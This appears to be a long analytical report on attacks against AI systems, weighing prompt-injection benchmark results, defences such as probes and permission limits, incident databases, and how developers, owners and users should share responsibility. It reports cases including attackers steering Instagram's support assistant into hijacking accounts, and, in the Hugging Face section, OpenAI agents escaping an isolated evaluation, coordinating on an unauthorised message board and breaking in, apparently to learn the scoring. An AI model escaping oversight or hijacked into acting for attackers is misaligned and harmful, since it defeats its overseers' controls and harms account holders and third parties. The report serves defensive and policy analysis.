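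Other developers' models did worse in Gray Swan's mixed benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan probably tested these models through the developers' public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports the results of OpenAI's own tests from its October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, which suggests that roughly 3% and 4% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI had trained both models on attacks, and 鲍 mentions no further defence against injection. 鲍 also does not say how many attempts the attacker had, so readers cannot compare these figures with Anthropic's.

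TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's earlier tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed. A model is evidently much better at recognising an attack in the conversation than in the material it works on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests.

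### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model and then trains it to respond correctly to those attacks. For a classifier, this means minimising the error on the worst version of each example instead of the example itself:

minimise over w: Σ (max over δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ, w), yᵢ))

The developer chooses which changes δ the model should withstand, such as changes of up to 0.01 at every point of a picture. If the email filter were trained this way, it might come to rely on only 20 points, with weights of size 0.5. The sizes of its weights would then add up to 10 instead of 50, so the swindler could lower the score by only 0.1. But the filter would ignore the other 980 points, so it might recognise fewer ordinary scams.

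A developer can't list every possible wording of an attack on a language model, so it needs a good supply of attacks to train the model on. OpenAI produces them with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The model can learn to ignore instructions in documents generally, but nobody can be sure how well this will work against attacks it hasn't trained on. For example, the newer version of Shade often succeeded against models that had resisted the older version.

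A model can also become too suspicious. 鲍 reports that OpenAI's newer models sometimes mistook obstacles in a test for prompt injections. An agent that dismisses a real warning as an attack could do harm, for instance by deleting a folder labeled as still needed by the accounts department.

### Marking and inspecting untrusted content

The wrapper can distinguish the user's text from text that came from a web page, so it can mark the outside text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart so that the model can treat it as material to read. But the marker is itself text, so it works only if the model has learned what it means and keeps following it even when the marked passage gives a persuasive reason to ignore it.

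Probes examine the content separately, so they do not depend on the main model's judgement in the same way. In the newer coding test, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. They helped Claude Sonnet 5 much less, reducing the share from 19.47% to 15.76%. The few attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 may also have been harder to distinguish from harmless content.

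If so, it weakens the usual argument for several layers of defence. If one layer misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, together they miss only 2%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the attacks that get past the first layer are also the most likely to get past the second, the combined figure could be as high as 10%. Layers therefore protect best when they examine different things. In Anthropic's browser product, for example, probes inspect the model's input and another program inspects the actions it tries to take.

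### Limiting what the agent can do

Limits set in ordinary software are more dependable, because that software does not treat the planted text as instructions. For example, a company can build an email-summarising assistant without a tool for sending files. An attacker who completely controlled the assistant's output could still mislead the employee reading it, but could not use a sending tool to take the files.

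An agent with few tools is also less useful, so some developers make its permissions depend on what it has read. Microsoft's FIDES does this with information flow control. Broadly, this method labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and keeps track of those labels as the agent works. For example, a rule might bar anything influenced by a stranger's email from deciding where confidential files go. An assistant that had read the EchoLeak email could still propose sending the files, but the software would block the transfer, however convincing the email was.

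The rule would also block some legitimate work. If a supplier emails to ask for last year's contract and an employee tells the assistant to handle the request, the supplier's email has influenced where a confidential file goes. The software can't use the labels alone to distinguish this request from attempted theft, so someone has to make an exception or send the contract by hand.

Restricting the model's actions would not have helped the city's purchasing clerk, because the contractor only wanted a favourable summary. The city could limit the damage by using a separate run of the model to read each bid and fill in a fixed form with the price, completion date and guarantee. An ordinary program could then compare the forms. The hidden line might still falsify the contractor's own form, but it could not change anyone else's, and the clerk could check the winning form against the PDF in a few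 minutes.

### Asking a person first

An agent can also ask a person for approval before taking a consequential action, such as paying an invoice or deleting records. This works well when such requests are rare and the person can judge them. A bookkeeper asked to approve a £40,000 payment to an unfamiliar account will probably call the supplier.

The approval request has to show the exact action the wrapper will carry out, including the account number and the amount. If the agent writes its own explanation, an attacker who controls the agent can make the action sound routine. The number of requests also matters, because someone who has approved hundreds of harmless ones may stop reading them.

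Developers therefore have a reason to let software decide routine cases. Claude Code now does this by default with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a program that blocks potentially dangerous actions. People can then focus on fewer decisions, but another imperfect model may be judging actions that a person used to approve.

### Should owners assume that the model can be fooled?

Rescorla describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage, mainly because nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a new input, even one very similar to those in its training. Tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, so an attacker can look for failures they missed. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable for ordinary errors because they are scattered, but an attacker who finds one input that works can send it to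 everybody.

Limiting an agent's permissions also protects against mistakes. An agent without permission to delete the customer database can't delete it, whether it follows a planted instruction or misunderstands its user. Limits are therefore worth having even if the owner expects few attacks.

There is a serious case for expecting the models to improve enough. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. It also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios. Anthropic listed resistance to injection among Opus 5's largest safety gains. The defences around the model have improved as well. In an earlier browser test that allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 7.6%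 to 1.4% by replacing old safeguards with new ones.

Optimists can add that models shouldn't have to resist manipulation perfectly. Companies let employees read email from strangers even though scammers sometimes fool them. If models become harder to deceive than employees, an owner who refuses to let a model act loses useful work and may gain little safety. Strict limits also tempt people to switch them off or to use an unapproved tool that has none.

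That is a good argument about how much risk to accept, but the evidence for a lasting solution is weaker. When Anthropic retested Opus 5 in September on a benchmark with more scenarios and 670 new attacks, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.8%, up from 2.0%. In February, VentureBeat had reported that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test with 200 attempts, but the newer Shade broke later models in nearly every coding scenario. The security company PromptArmor, which has an interest in finding such weaknesses, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on leading models from every provider. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

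The two positions' recommendations differ mainly when an agent's mistakes would be harmful and hard to reverse. An owner could reasonably let a well-tested model sort newsletters or draft replies with little supervision, since a successful attack would do little damage. Before letting the model handle payments or confidential files, the owner would need evidence that it withstands attackers who keep adapting to it. In the newer coding test, Shade still found a successful attack in at least 36 of the 40 scenarios for every Claude model that Gray Swan tested without probes.

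## What recorded incidents show, and the cases that fit neither category

Laboratory tests such as Gray Swan's measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often people attempt them or how often AI does harm in other ways. For that, researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports. The databases hold many more cases of deliberate misuse than of abuse, partly because misuse is easier to notice. A break-in by OpenAI's own agents, one of the most serious incidents of 2026, was neither misuse nor abuse.

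### Nine thousand incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three databases to find out whether companies warn American investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose curators select incidents one by one, supplied 2,872 cases. The OECD's monitor, which groups news reports about AI, supplied another 6,129. The paper includes a report from the monitor only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. It counts a continuing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident. The combined dataset contains 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

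A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the classifying. It read each record and the articles linked to it, chose labels from a written codebook, and had to support each label with an exact quotation. A person then labelled 100 of the incidents independently. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how well the two agreed with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by luck:

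κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was a kappa of 0.92. If two coders would agree on half the labels by guessing, this means they agreed on 96%.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, the two models agreed well on the kind of risk (0.88 to 0.90) but less consistently on which organisation had been using the system (0.66 to 0.84). The lower agreement matters because the distinction between misuse and abuse depends on who was using the system. Two models from the same company may also make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the check by a person.

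Allmendinger and colleagues put 3,828 incidents, or 43%, under "malicious actors and misuse". This category covers propaganda, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, and fraud and manipulation aimed at particular people, including sexual deepfakes. For 1,706 of these incidents, the records list no organisation that built or ran the AI system. For example, a news story about a swindler who cloned a grandson's voice may not identify the program used, because neither the victim nor the police know what it was.

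A case can usually be classified without the name of the AI system involved. Whether the scammer used a company's voice service or ran a downloaded model, it was misuse unless the developer had built the program for fraud. But without the name, nobody can assess whether the developer should have blocked the request or closed the account.

### What the 43% leaves out and takes in

The codebook separates harm done with AI from attacks on the AI itself, which it lists under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". That heading includes prompt injection, poisoning, model theft and jailbreaking. The contractor's white text would go there, so the 3,828 incidents should contain little abuse.

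The incident figures are not a count of misuse, because some misuse is classified as something else. The employer who ran a clinic's blood-test model on a healthy workforce meant no harm, so that case would probably be classified as a system failure or as unsafe reliance on AI. The codebook lists jailbreaks as attacks, although a jailbreak by a permitted user is misuse.

The 43% can also include harm from systems that people used exactly as the developer intended. A "nudify" app, for example, is built solely to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. A schoolboy who uses it on a classmate wrongs her badly, but the case is neither misuse nor abuse, because he uses the app for its intended purpose, which is itself harmful, and does not manipulate it.

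Another part of the codebook comes closer to the distinction. Coders record whether the harm arose within the developer's intended purpose or from misuse and, if from misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. "Third party" means an attacker or fraudster acting "on or through" the system, so the label covers both the contractor who manipulates a model and a swindler who uses one. Allmendinger and colleagues released these labels with their data, but their article is about company disclosures and gives no totals for the labels. They do report that in most of the fraud cases they could match to company filings, a user or third party had misused the system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook.

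### Four counts compared

Earlier and smaller studies found very different shares.

| Count | Incidents | Malicious use or misuse | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 92 | 8 (9%) | Anything with some malicious intent |
| AI Incident Database | 988 | 283 (29%) | Harm done with AI, but not attacks on it |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | 3,828 (43%) | The same |
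| Huwyler | 133 | 81 (61%) | Also prompt injection, jailbreaking and employees' unapproved use of AI |

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed every incident then in the AI Incident Database. Of the eight malicious ones, three involved people on social media manipulating an AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. One involved AI-generated video and audio that misrepresented a public official. In two others, the malice was arguably the AI's own. For example, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players.

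The figures in the second row come from a later classification of the same database, the AI Incident Database. It places 193 of the 283 malicious cases under fraud, scams and manipulation, and 84 under disinformation and surveillance. Convincing fakes became cheap to make between the two counts, so some of the increase is surely real. But the 43% can't be treated as a continuation of the same trend, because two-thirds of Allmendinger and colleagues' incidents came from the OECD's monitor, where material is selected differently.

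The 61% is the least reliable of the four figures because Huwyler describes the sample in two conflicting ways. In the methods section, the incidents date from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and bias are the most common problems. In the results section, they all come from less than six months of 2025, and misuse is the most common. Huwyler counts 81 cases of misuse, 36 of unreliable outputs and seven involving suppliers. The other six categories, which include poisoning and adversarial inputs, have only nine incidents in total.

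### What never reaches a database

An act appears in these databases only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. The AI Incident Database is therefore meant to be read as a record of "public incidents". A research assistant assembled much of its early collection by searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results. The MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories Allmendinger and colleagues used, also carries a warning about sampling bias, because people submit incidents voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world and that some entries record allegations, not established facts.

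Companies do little to fill the gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues were able to check 1,901 incidents against the companies' filings from before and after the event, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them.

One entry can also stand for many acts. The AI Incident Database has one entry for an April 2025 Anthropic report that described a network of more than 100 social media bots, a recruitment fraud, an attempt to get into security cameras with leaked passwords, and a novice's malware. The breakdown of the 283 malicious cases implies that at most about six involved cyberattacks or weapons, whereas Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that one company banned in a single year for malicious hacking. Researchers can use the databases to learn what kinds of harm occur, but not how often.

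Gaps in the incident databases distort the comparison between misuse and abuse. A fraud victim usually discovers the loss and has reason to report it, but a company with a poisoned model may never find out, since a backdoored model can pass all the ordinary tests. If scams and poisonings were equally common, but one scam in 20 and one poisoning in 1,000 became public, the databases would hold 50 scams for every poisoning. The databases are therefore good evidence that malicious misuse is widespread, but weak evidence that abuse is rare.

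Even when people suspect poisoning, it can be hard to establish. The AI Incident Database records an allegation that Pravda, a Moscow-based network, flooded the internet with pro-Kremlin falsehoods so that AI models would absorb them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time and cited its pages as legitimate sources. Those citations suggest that some chatbots found the pages through a live search, which would mean the falsehoods entered as outside content while the model was running. Other falsehoods may have come from training. Either way, it is abuse if the network meant to mislead the models, but removing the pages from search results would not change what a model had already learned.

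### Tay: one message, two effects

Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016, is usually cited as an example of poisoning. Microsoft took it offline within a day. The case is harder to classify than it looks because users did everything through the ordinary chat, which Microsoft had invited them to use.

Coaxing a rude reply out of Tay was misuse, and deliberately corrupting what it learned was abuse, but a single message could do both. Someone who typed a crude joke without knowing that Tay learned from its conversations did not commit abuse, even if the joke corrupted what Tay learned.

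Microsoft's design therefore helped determine what kind of wrong its users could do. If the company had stopped Tay from learning before releasing it, the same messages could only have been misuse. The harm would also have been smaller, because each user would have had to coax the insults out of Tay separately.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its currency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was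 and who their colleagues were.

In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, one with the supposed head of a nonexistent company, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes the last stage, in which they ran a malicious script from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the final transfer came almost four hours after the first. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

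The attackers had no permission to use the AI tool, so using it against Binance was abuse. But neither Constantin nor The Straits Times explains what they had the tool do. They may have sent it requests as if they were the engineer, and it may have carried them out as it was supposed to. Or they may have planted instructions for it to read while it was working for somebody else. In the first case, training the model to ignore planted text would not have helped, because the requests would have come through the engineer's access. The remedy would be to limit what an engineer can do through the tool.

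The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. That seems right, so the case is weak evidence of how dangerous AI has made criminals. It is better evidence of the risk a company takes in giving an internal AI tool wide access, because anyone who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use the tool.

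### Sabotage by someone with access

Some saboteurs already have access to the systems they attack, whereas the Binance attackers had to steal an employee's. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with an AI model's training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected.

If a stranger had broken in and done the same thing, it would have been abuse. But an intern whose job includes training models has permission to act at that point and is not an outsider. "Misuse" doesn't fit well either, since the intern was not applying a finished system to the wrong task. A supplier who plants a backdoor in a model that a customer has paid for is in much the same position, because both betray the people who gave them legitimate control over what a model learns.

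An employee of the company can still be an outsider in this sense. Suppose a call-centre worker at the telephone company has permission to run the message classifier, but adds false labels to the examples that the developer will use to train the next version. The worker is an outsider to the training, as Tay's users were, so this is abuse. To classify such a case, an investigator has to find out what the person's permission covered, which their job title may not show.

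### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

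OpenAI did not misuse the agents, because it was testing them as planned and nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. There was no abuse either, because no outsider had corrupted their training or planted instructions for them. The agents influenced one another through the message board, much as hidden text in an email influences an AI assistant, but no person had written those messages. An investigator can name only people or organisations as the actor, and none of them chose the break-in.

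OpenAI let agents that were capable hackers run in an environment they could escape. This could fairly be called misuse through carelessness if its staff broke the company's own conditions for such tests. But if the staff followed those conditions and the isolation failed, the fault was in the precautions. Calling every failed precaution misuse would leave no way to distinguish a developer who builds weak safeguards from a customer who bypasses sound ones. OpenAI may still be to blame, and California has sued it over the attack.

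The AI Incident Database has a category for "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which fits the break-in better. The database lists 261 incidents under the safety and limitations of AI systems. In 253 of them, the system was not capable or reliable enough, so at most about eight could be cases of an AI pursuing its own goals.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sorts harm done by agents according to whether the agent's operator intended it. It treats the break-in as unintentional, along with an agent that harasses customers because its operator told it to reduce cancellations, and an agent that steals data because of an instruction hidden in a web page. All three look alike to the people they harm, but only the hidden instruction is abuse by an outsider, whom investigators could try to find.

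Chocron and colleagues focus more on identifying whose agent it was. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the agents to OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the two companies discovered the connection only when they combined their investigations.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that depend on a model hosted by an AI company:

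1. An authorised body, such as a police force, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference number in a support message.
2. The agent passes the phrase to its model along with everything else it reads.
3. The authorised body gives the phrase and a narrow range of times to the AI companies, which search their logs for it.
4. A match identifies the account behind the agent.

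A criminal could try to remove the marker by having a program reword everything before the model reads it. For such cases, the marker is a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so removing it would also make the agent worse at its work. The method doesn't work on agents that run entirely on their operators' own computers. It also identifies only an account, so investigators would still have to work out whether the account holder misused the agent, an outsider hijacked it, or nobody intended the harm.

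### Authority decides most cases, but not all

The question about authority classifies more cases than any of the other three. In a typical recorded fraud, somebody had permission to use an image or voice generator and broke the conditions, which is enough to call it misuse. Authority is less clear when a company opens a system to almost everyone. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Instagram's AI support assistant to link other people's accounts to new email addresses. They took over accounts including the former Obama White House account and the retailer Sephora's.

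| Event | Who acted, and with what authority | Point of influence | Against whose wishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify app | A user, with full permission | The request | The person in the photograph | Neither |
| Instagram takeovers | Members of the public, with permission to ask for help | The request | Meta's and the account holders' | Misuse, but close to abuse |
| Binance theft | Outsiders, with stolen access | The request or outside content | Binance's | Abuse |
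| ByteDance intern | An insider, with access to training | Training | ByteDance's | Neither |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents that nobody had directed | None by a person | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's | Neither |

Allmendinger and colleagues class the Instagram takeovers as an attack on the AI system, and the AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, which owns Instagram. The hackers were users under the four questions, because Meta had offered the assistant to people who needed help with an account and the hackers asked it for help. That answer is consistent with counting jailbreaking as misuse, but it is not very informative, because practically anyone could get permission to use the assistant, and closing the hackers' accounts would not have stopped them from opening new ones. The hackers also had no authority over the accounts they took, so a reader who focuses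 on those accounts could reasonably call the takeovers abuse.

The account holders lost control of their accounts, whichever label is used for the incident. The label mattered less than the fact that Meta had given the assistant the power to change an account's email address, and the assistant could do so without reliably establishing who was asking.

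## Dividing the safeguards among developer, owner and user

Meta built Instagram's support assistant and decided what it could do, so Meta could have prevented the takeovers by itself. More often, one company builds the model, another runs it, and the second company's staff use it. After an incident, each of the three can name something the others should have done. Lawyers and economists have an old rule for such cases that gives each duty to the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

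### The cheapest precaution

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in his work on accidents, developed the idea of placing responsibility on the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom lawyers now call the "least-cost avoider". A related test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard. Under Hand's test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

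For a precaution that protects several owners at once, the comparison is:

B < n · (p₀ − p₁) · L

Here B is the yearly cost of the precaution, n is the number of owners it protects, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly risk to each owner before and after the precaution, and L is the loss if the harm happens.

Suppose a developer supplies one model to 1,000 owners. Each owner would lose $50,000 if the model turned out to be poisoned, and the same amount if the owner's staff misused it. The developer can check its training data more thoroughly, and each owner can train its staff.

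| | Data check by the developer | Staff training by one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly risk to each owner | Falls from 2% to 0.5% | Falls from 10% to 2% |
| Expected saving per owner | $750 | $4,000 |
| Owners protected | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected saving in all | $750,000 | $4,000 |

The data check is clearly worth doing, but no owner would spend $200,000 to save $750. In principle, 267 owners could share the cost and still come out slightly ahead. But each would do better by leaving the others to pay, because a cleaner model protects everyone who uses it. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) points out that a person who poisons a model can cause problems for all its users, so one check before release can help all of them. The developer can recover the cost by adding $200 to each owner's price.

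A backdoored model can pass all the ordinary tests, so owners can't tell a checked model from an unchecked one. If they could, they would gladly pay $200 to save $750, and the developer would probably run the check without any duty to do so. As it is, a competitor could skip the check, claim to have done it and charge less.

The owner should pay for the staff training, which costs half as much as it saves. The developer could offer a course to all 1,000 owners, but it doesn't know what each owner's staff are tempted to use the model for.

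This assumes the owner bears the loss. When the telephone company ran its customer-message classifier on cover letters, most of the harm fell on job applicants. If four-fifths of the $50,000 loss fell on other people, the training would save the owner only $800, and an owner who cared only about its own costs would skip it. The owner would still be the least-cost avoider, but it would need an outside reason to act, such as having to compensate the applicants.

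Each party's best choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose an owner could prevent 40% of its losses from poisoning by spending $300 a year to compare the model's answers with another model's. This would save the owner $400 if the developer didn't check its data, but only $100 if it did, so the comparison would be worth the money only without the developer's check. If the developer did nothing and all 1,000 owners made the comparison, they would spend $300,000 to save $400,000, a much worse bargain than the data check.

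In practice, the probabilities are the hardest part of the rule to estimate. Nobody knows how likely poisoning is, because the incident databases can't show how often it happens. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing two parties than for working out how much either should spend.

### Who can see the problem and who can act

Even without probabilities, we can ask who would notice a problem and who could do something about it. The answers depend on where the person causing the harm acts on the system.

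| Point of influence | Who can see the problem | Who can act | Safeguard that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer and its data suppliers | The developer, before release | Records of where data came from, filtering, tests for backdoors |
| Parameters | Whoever holds the weights | The developer of a hosted model, or the owner of a downloaded copy | Limits on who can change the weights, checks that a copy is genuine |
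| Request | The developer sees the text and the account, and the owner knows the purpose | Both, and the user | Refusals and account monitoring by the developer, rules and staff training by the owner |
| Outside content | The owner knows what the system reads, and the developer knows how often planted text fools the model | Both | Training and published test results from the developer, limited permissions from the owner |

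The developer is the obvious choice to be responsible for safeguards only where the training data is concerned. For requests and outside content, each party has only part of the information needed, so each needs its own duty.

Users can do less, though some of it takes very little effort. The purchasing clerk could not have seen the contractor's white text, but could report in a minute that a summary praised a bid for no apparent reason. If the report reached the developer, it could help every other owner of the same model.

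Asking users to approve each action is a weaker safeguard because people may stop reading the requests. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic found users of its programming agent approved about 93% of requests, although most were probably harmless.

### The divisions that companies publish

Cloud companies faced a similar problem when businesses began moving their computing onto rented servers. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes confusion over whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach, before it became clear that both were. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Amazon is responsible for the hardware, software, networks and buildings that run its cloud, and Microsoft for its physical hosts, networks and data centres. The customer's share varies with the service, but under Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility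 model*, the customer is always responsible for its data, devices, accounts and identities. This mostly fits the least-cost rule, since only the customer knows, for instance, which employees have left and should lose access.

Microsoft distinguishes the platform that runs an AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Customers who build their own model do most of the safeguarding work, while those who buy Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made assistant, do the least. Microsoft still leaves Copilot customers to manage how they use the service and secure the data they put into it.

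Microsoft recommends that customers start with products like Copilot because these demand the least responsibility and expertise from them. The advice is reasonable for a small firm with no security staff, but Microsoft also stands to gain sales from it.

Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness (the software around the model), the tools and the environment. It argues that even a well-trained model can be exploited if a tool is too permissive or the harness is badly configured. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, supports this. Anthropic is known mainly for its models, so it benefits when people pay more attention to the other layers. But it also makes harnesses, so it can't pass all responsibility for them to its customers.

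The most detailed division is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI. It splits a system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, so that companies don't spend the hours after an incident blaming one another. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a customer-service chatbot:

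- The model's developer is accountable for how easily planted instructions fool the model, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud company is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, which limits the damage.
- The firm that built the chatbot is accountable for checking inputs and controlling access to the database.
- The organisation running the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it may reach and for having a plan when something goes wrong.

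The least-cost rule would give a similar result. The cheapest precaution is probably to deny the chatbot access to the personal data, which is up to the last two parties.

However, CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. For the most autonomous agents, it splits accountability between the agent platform's provider and the application's developer. It also gives a customer that runs its own model on rented servers "full accountability" for training data governance. Naming one accountable party may prevent an argument, but a customer that downloaded the model can't govern its training data, because the training was over before the customer had a copy.

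CoSAI's reviewers included employees of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta. CoSAI tells vendors to expect faster sales and lower support costs, and it leaves liability to laws and contracts. It also notes that Amazon's cloud business had not published a shared-responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

The division could still be right despite these interests, but they are a reason to look for duties that burden the companies. CoSAI does expect model developers to verify the sources and licences of their training data and to disclose weaknesses in their models, both of which customers would have trouble doing for themselves.

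### When nobody sees the whole supply chain

To apply the least-cost rule, someone has to know which party could have prevented the harm. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that often nobody does. Companies now assemble AI products from services that other companies control. Each company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but little beyond that, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Assessing a risk requires knowing how the developer built the model and what people use it for, and in many cases no single company knows enough about both.

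Suppose the city bought its bid-comparison tool from a reseller, who got it from a software firm that rents the underlying model. The software firm added a standing instruction to favour well-documented bids, and the reseller added another to keep summaries short. Small contractors then start losing more often. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in such a chain can see only its own instructions. None of them can tell whether the bias comes from its own instructions, somebody else's or the combination.

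In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, partnership and other ties. Their map leaves out private contracts, where two companies would usually settle who checks what.

According to *No One to Blame* (2026), every boundary between organisations is an opportunity to shift blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is fairer than holding the last company in the chain responsible for everything. But if a company's duties depended only on what it already knew, it would have a reason not to find out more.

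Finding out is therefore also a precaution, and often an easy one. The reseller could have emailed the software firm to ask for its instructions, and the firm could have put them in its manual. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it passes between companies, and having AI providers ask customers about their purposes, much as banks do. They warn that checks on customers reveal only a step or two of the chain of companies.

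Some harms will still be too expensive to trace. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that because blame is hard to assign among many contributors, some people have already argued for strict liability, under which a company pays without proof that it was at fault.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer refuse requests or close accounts. Rescorla adds that anyone can retrain such a model for far less than the original training cost. The owner of each copy then has nearly all the controls, which works if the owner is a careful hospital but not if the owner is a swindler.

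A developer that publishes a model's weights is still responsible for checking the training data. Nobody else can check the data as well, and the check protects everyone who downloads the model, so n in Hand's comparison may be much larger than 1,000.

The developer's last good opportunity to act against deliberate misuse is before release. It can weigh the harm that publishing the model's weights would add against the benefits people would lose if it kept them private or removed a dangerous ability first. Only added harm counts, because withholding a model prevents little if an equally capable one is already available. Rescorla thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models and wants policy to focus on the effects of misuse. The least-cost avoider may then be someone outside the AI industry, such as a bank that delays a suspicious payment.

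### Agents with too much access

Suppose an online shop connects an agent to its entire customer database so it can answer questions about deliveries. The agent needs order numbers and delivery dates, but it can also read addresses and complaints. The shop could fix this in an afternoon, whereas the model's developer doesn't know the database exists. The shop should therefore be responsible for limiting the agent's access.

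The shop may not know that it has this duty or how to carry it out. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) write in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that only 29% of companies call themselves fully equipped against AI threats. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding its customers unprepared, but the companies might also exaggerate how prepared they are.

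The firm that built the agent can use default settings to make owners less likely to grant it too much access. If the connection screen grants access to everything unless the owner unticks a box, many owners will leave the box ticked. Setting a narrow default takes the firm a little work once. An owner that then widens the access has made its own decision and should answer for it.

CoSAI's scheme shifts responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous. The owner or user is accountable while a person starts each action. The application's developer becomes accountable once the agent carries out whole plans, and the platform's provider shares that accountability when people handle only exceptions. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) similarly reports that economic research tends to find developers are the least-cost avoiders, meaning the party able to prevent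 harm at the lowest cost. The person operating a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator.

This argument is good for how an agent behaves but weaker for what it can access. The shop chose to connect the agent to the whole database, however independently the agent works, and may also have chosen to let it run overnight without review. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that reducing operators' liability as agents become more autonomous would create a perverse incentive, because operators could avoid paying by failing to control their agents.

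### Agents that nobody can trace to an owner

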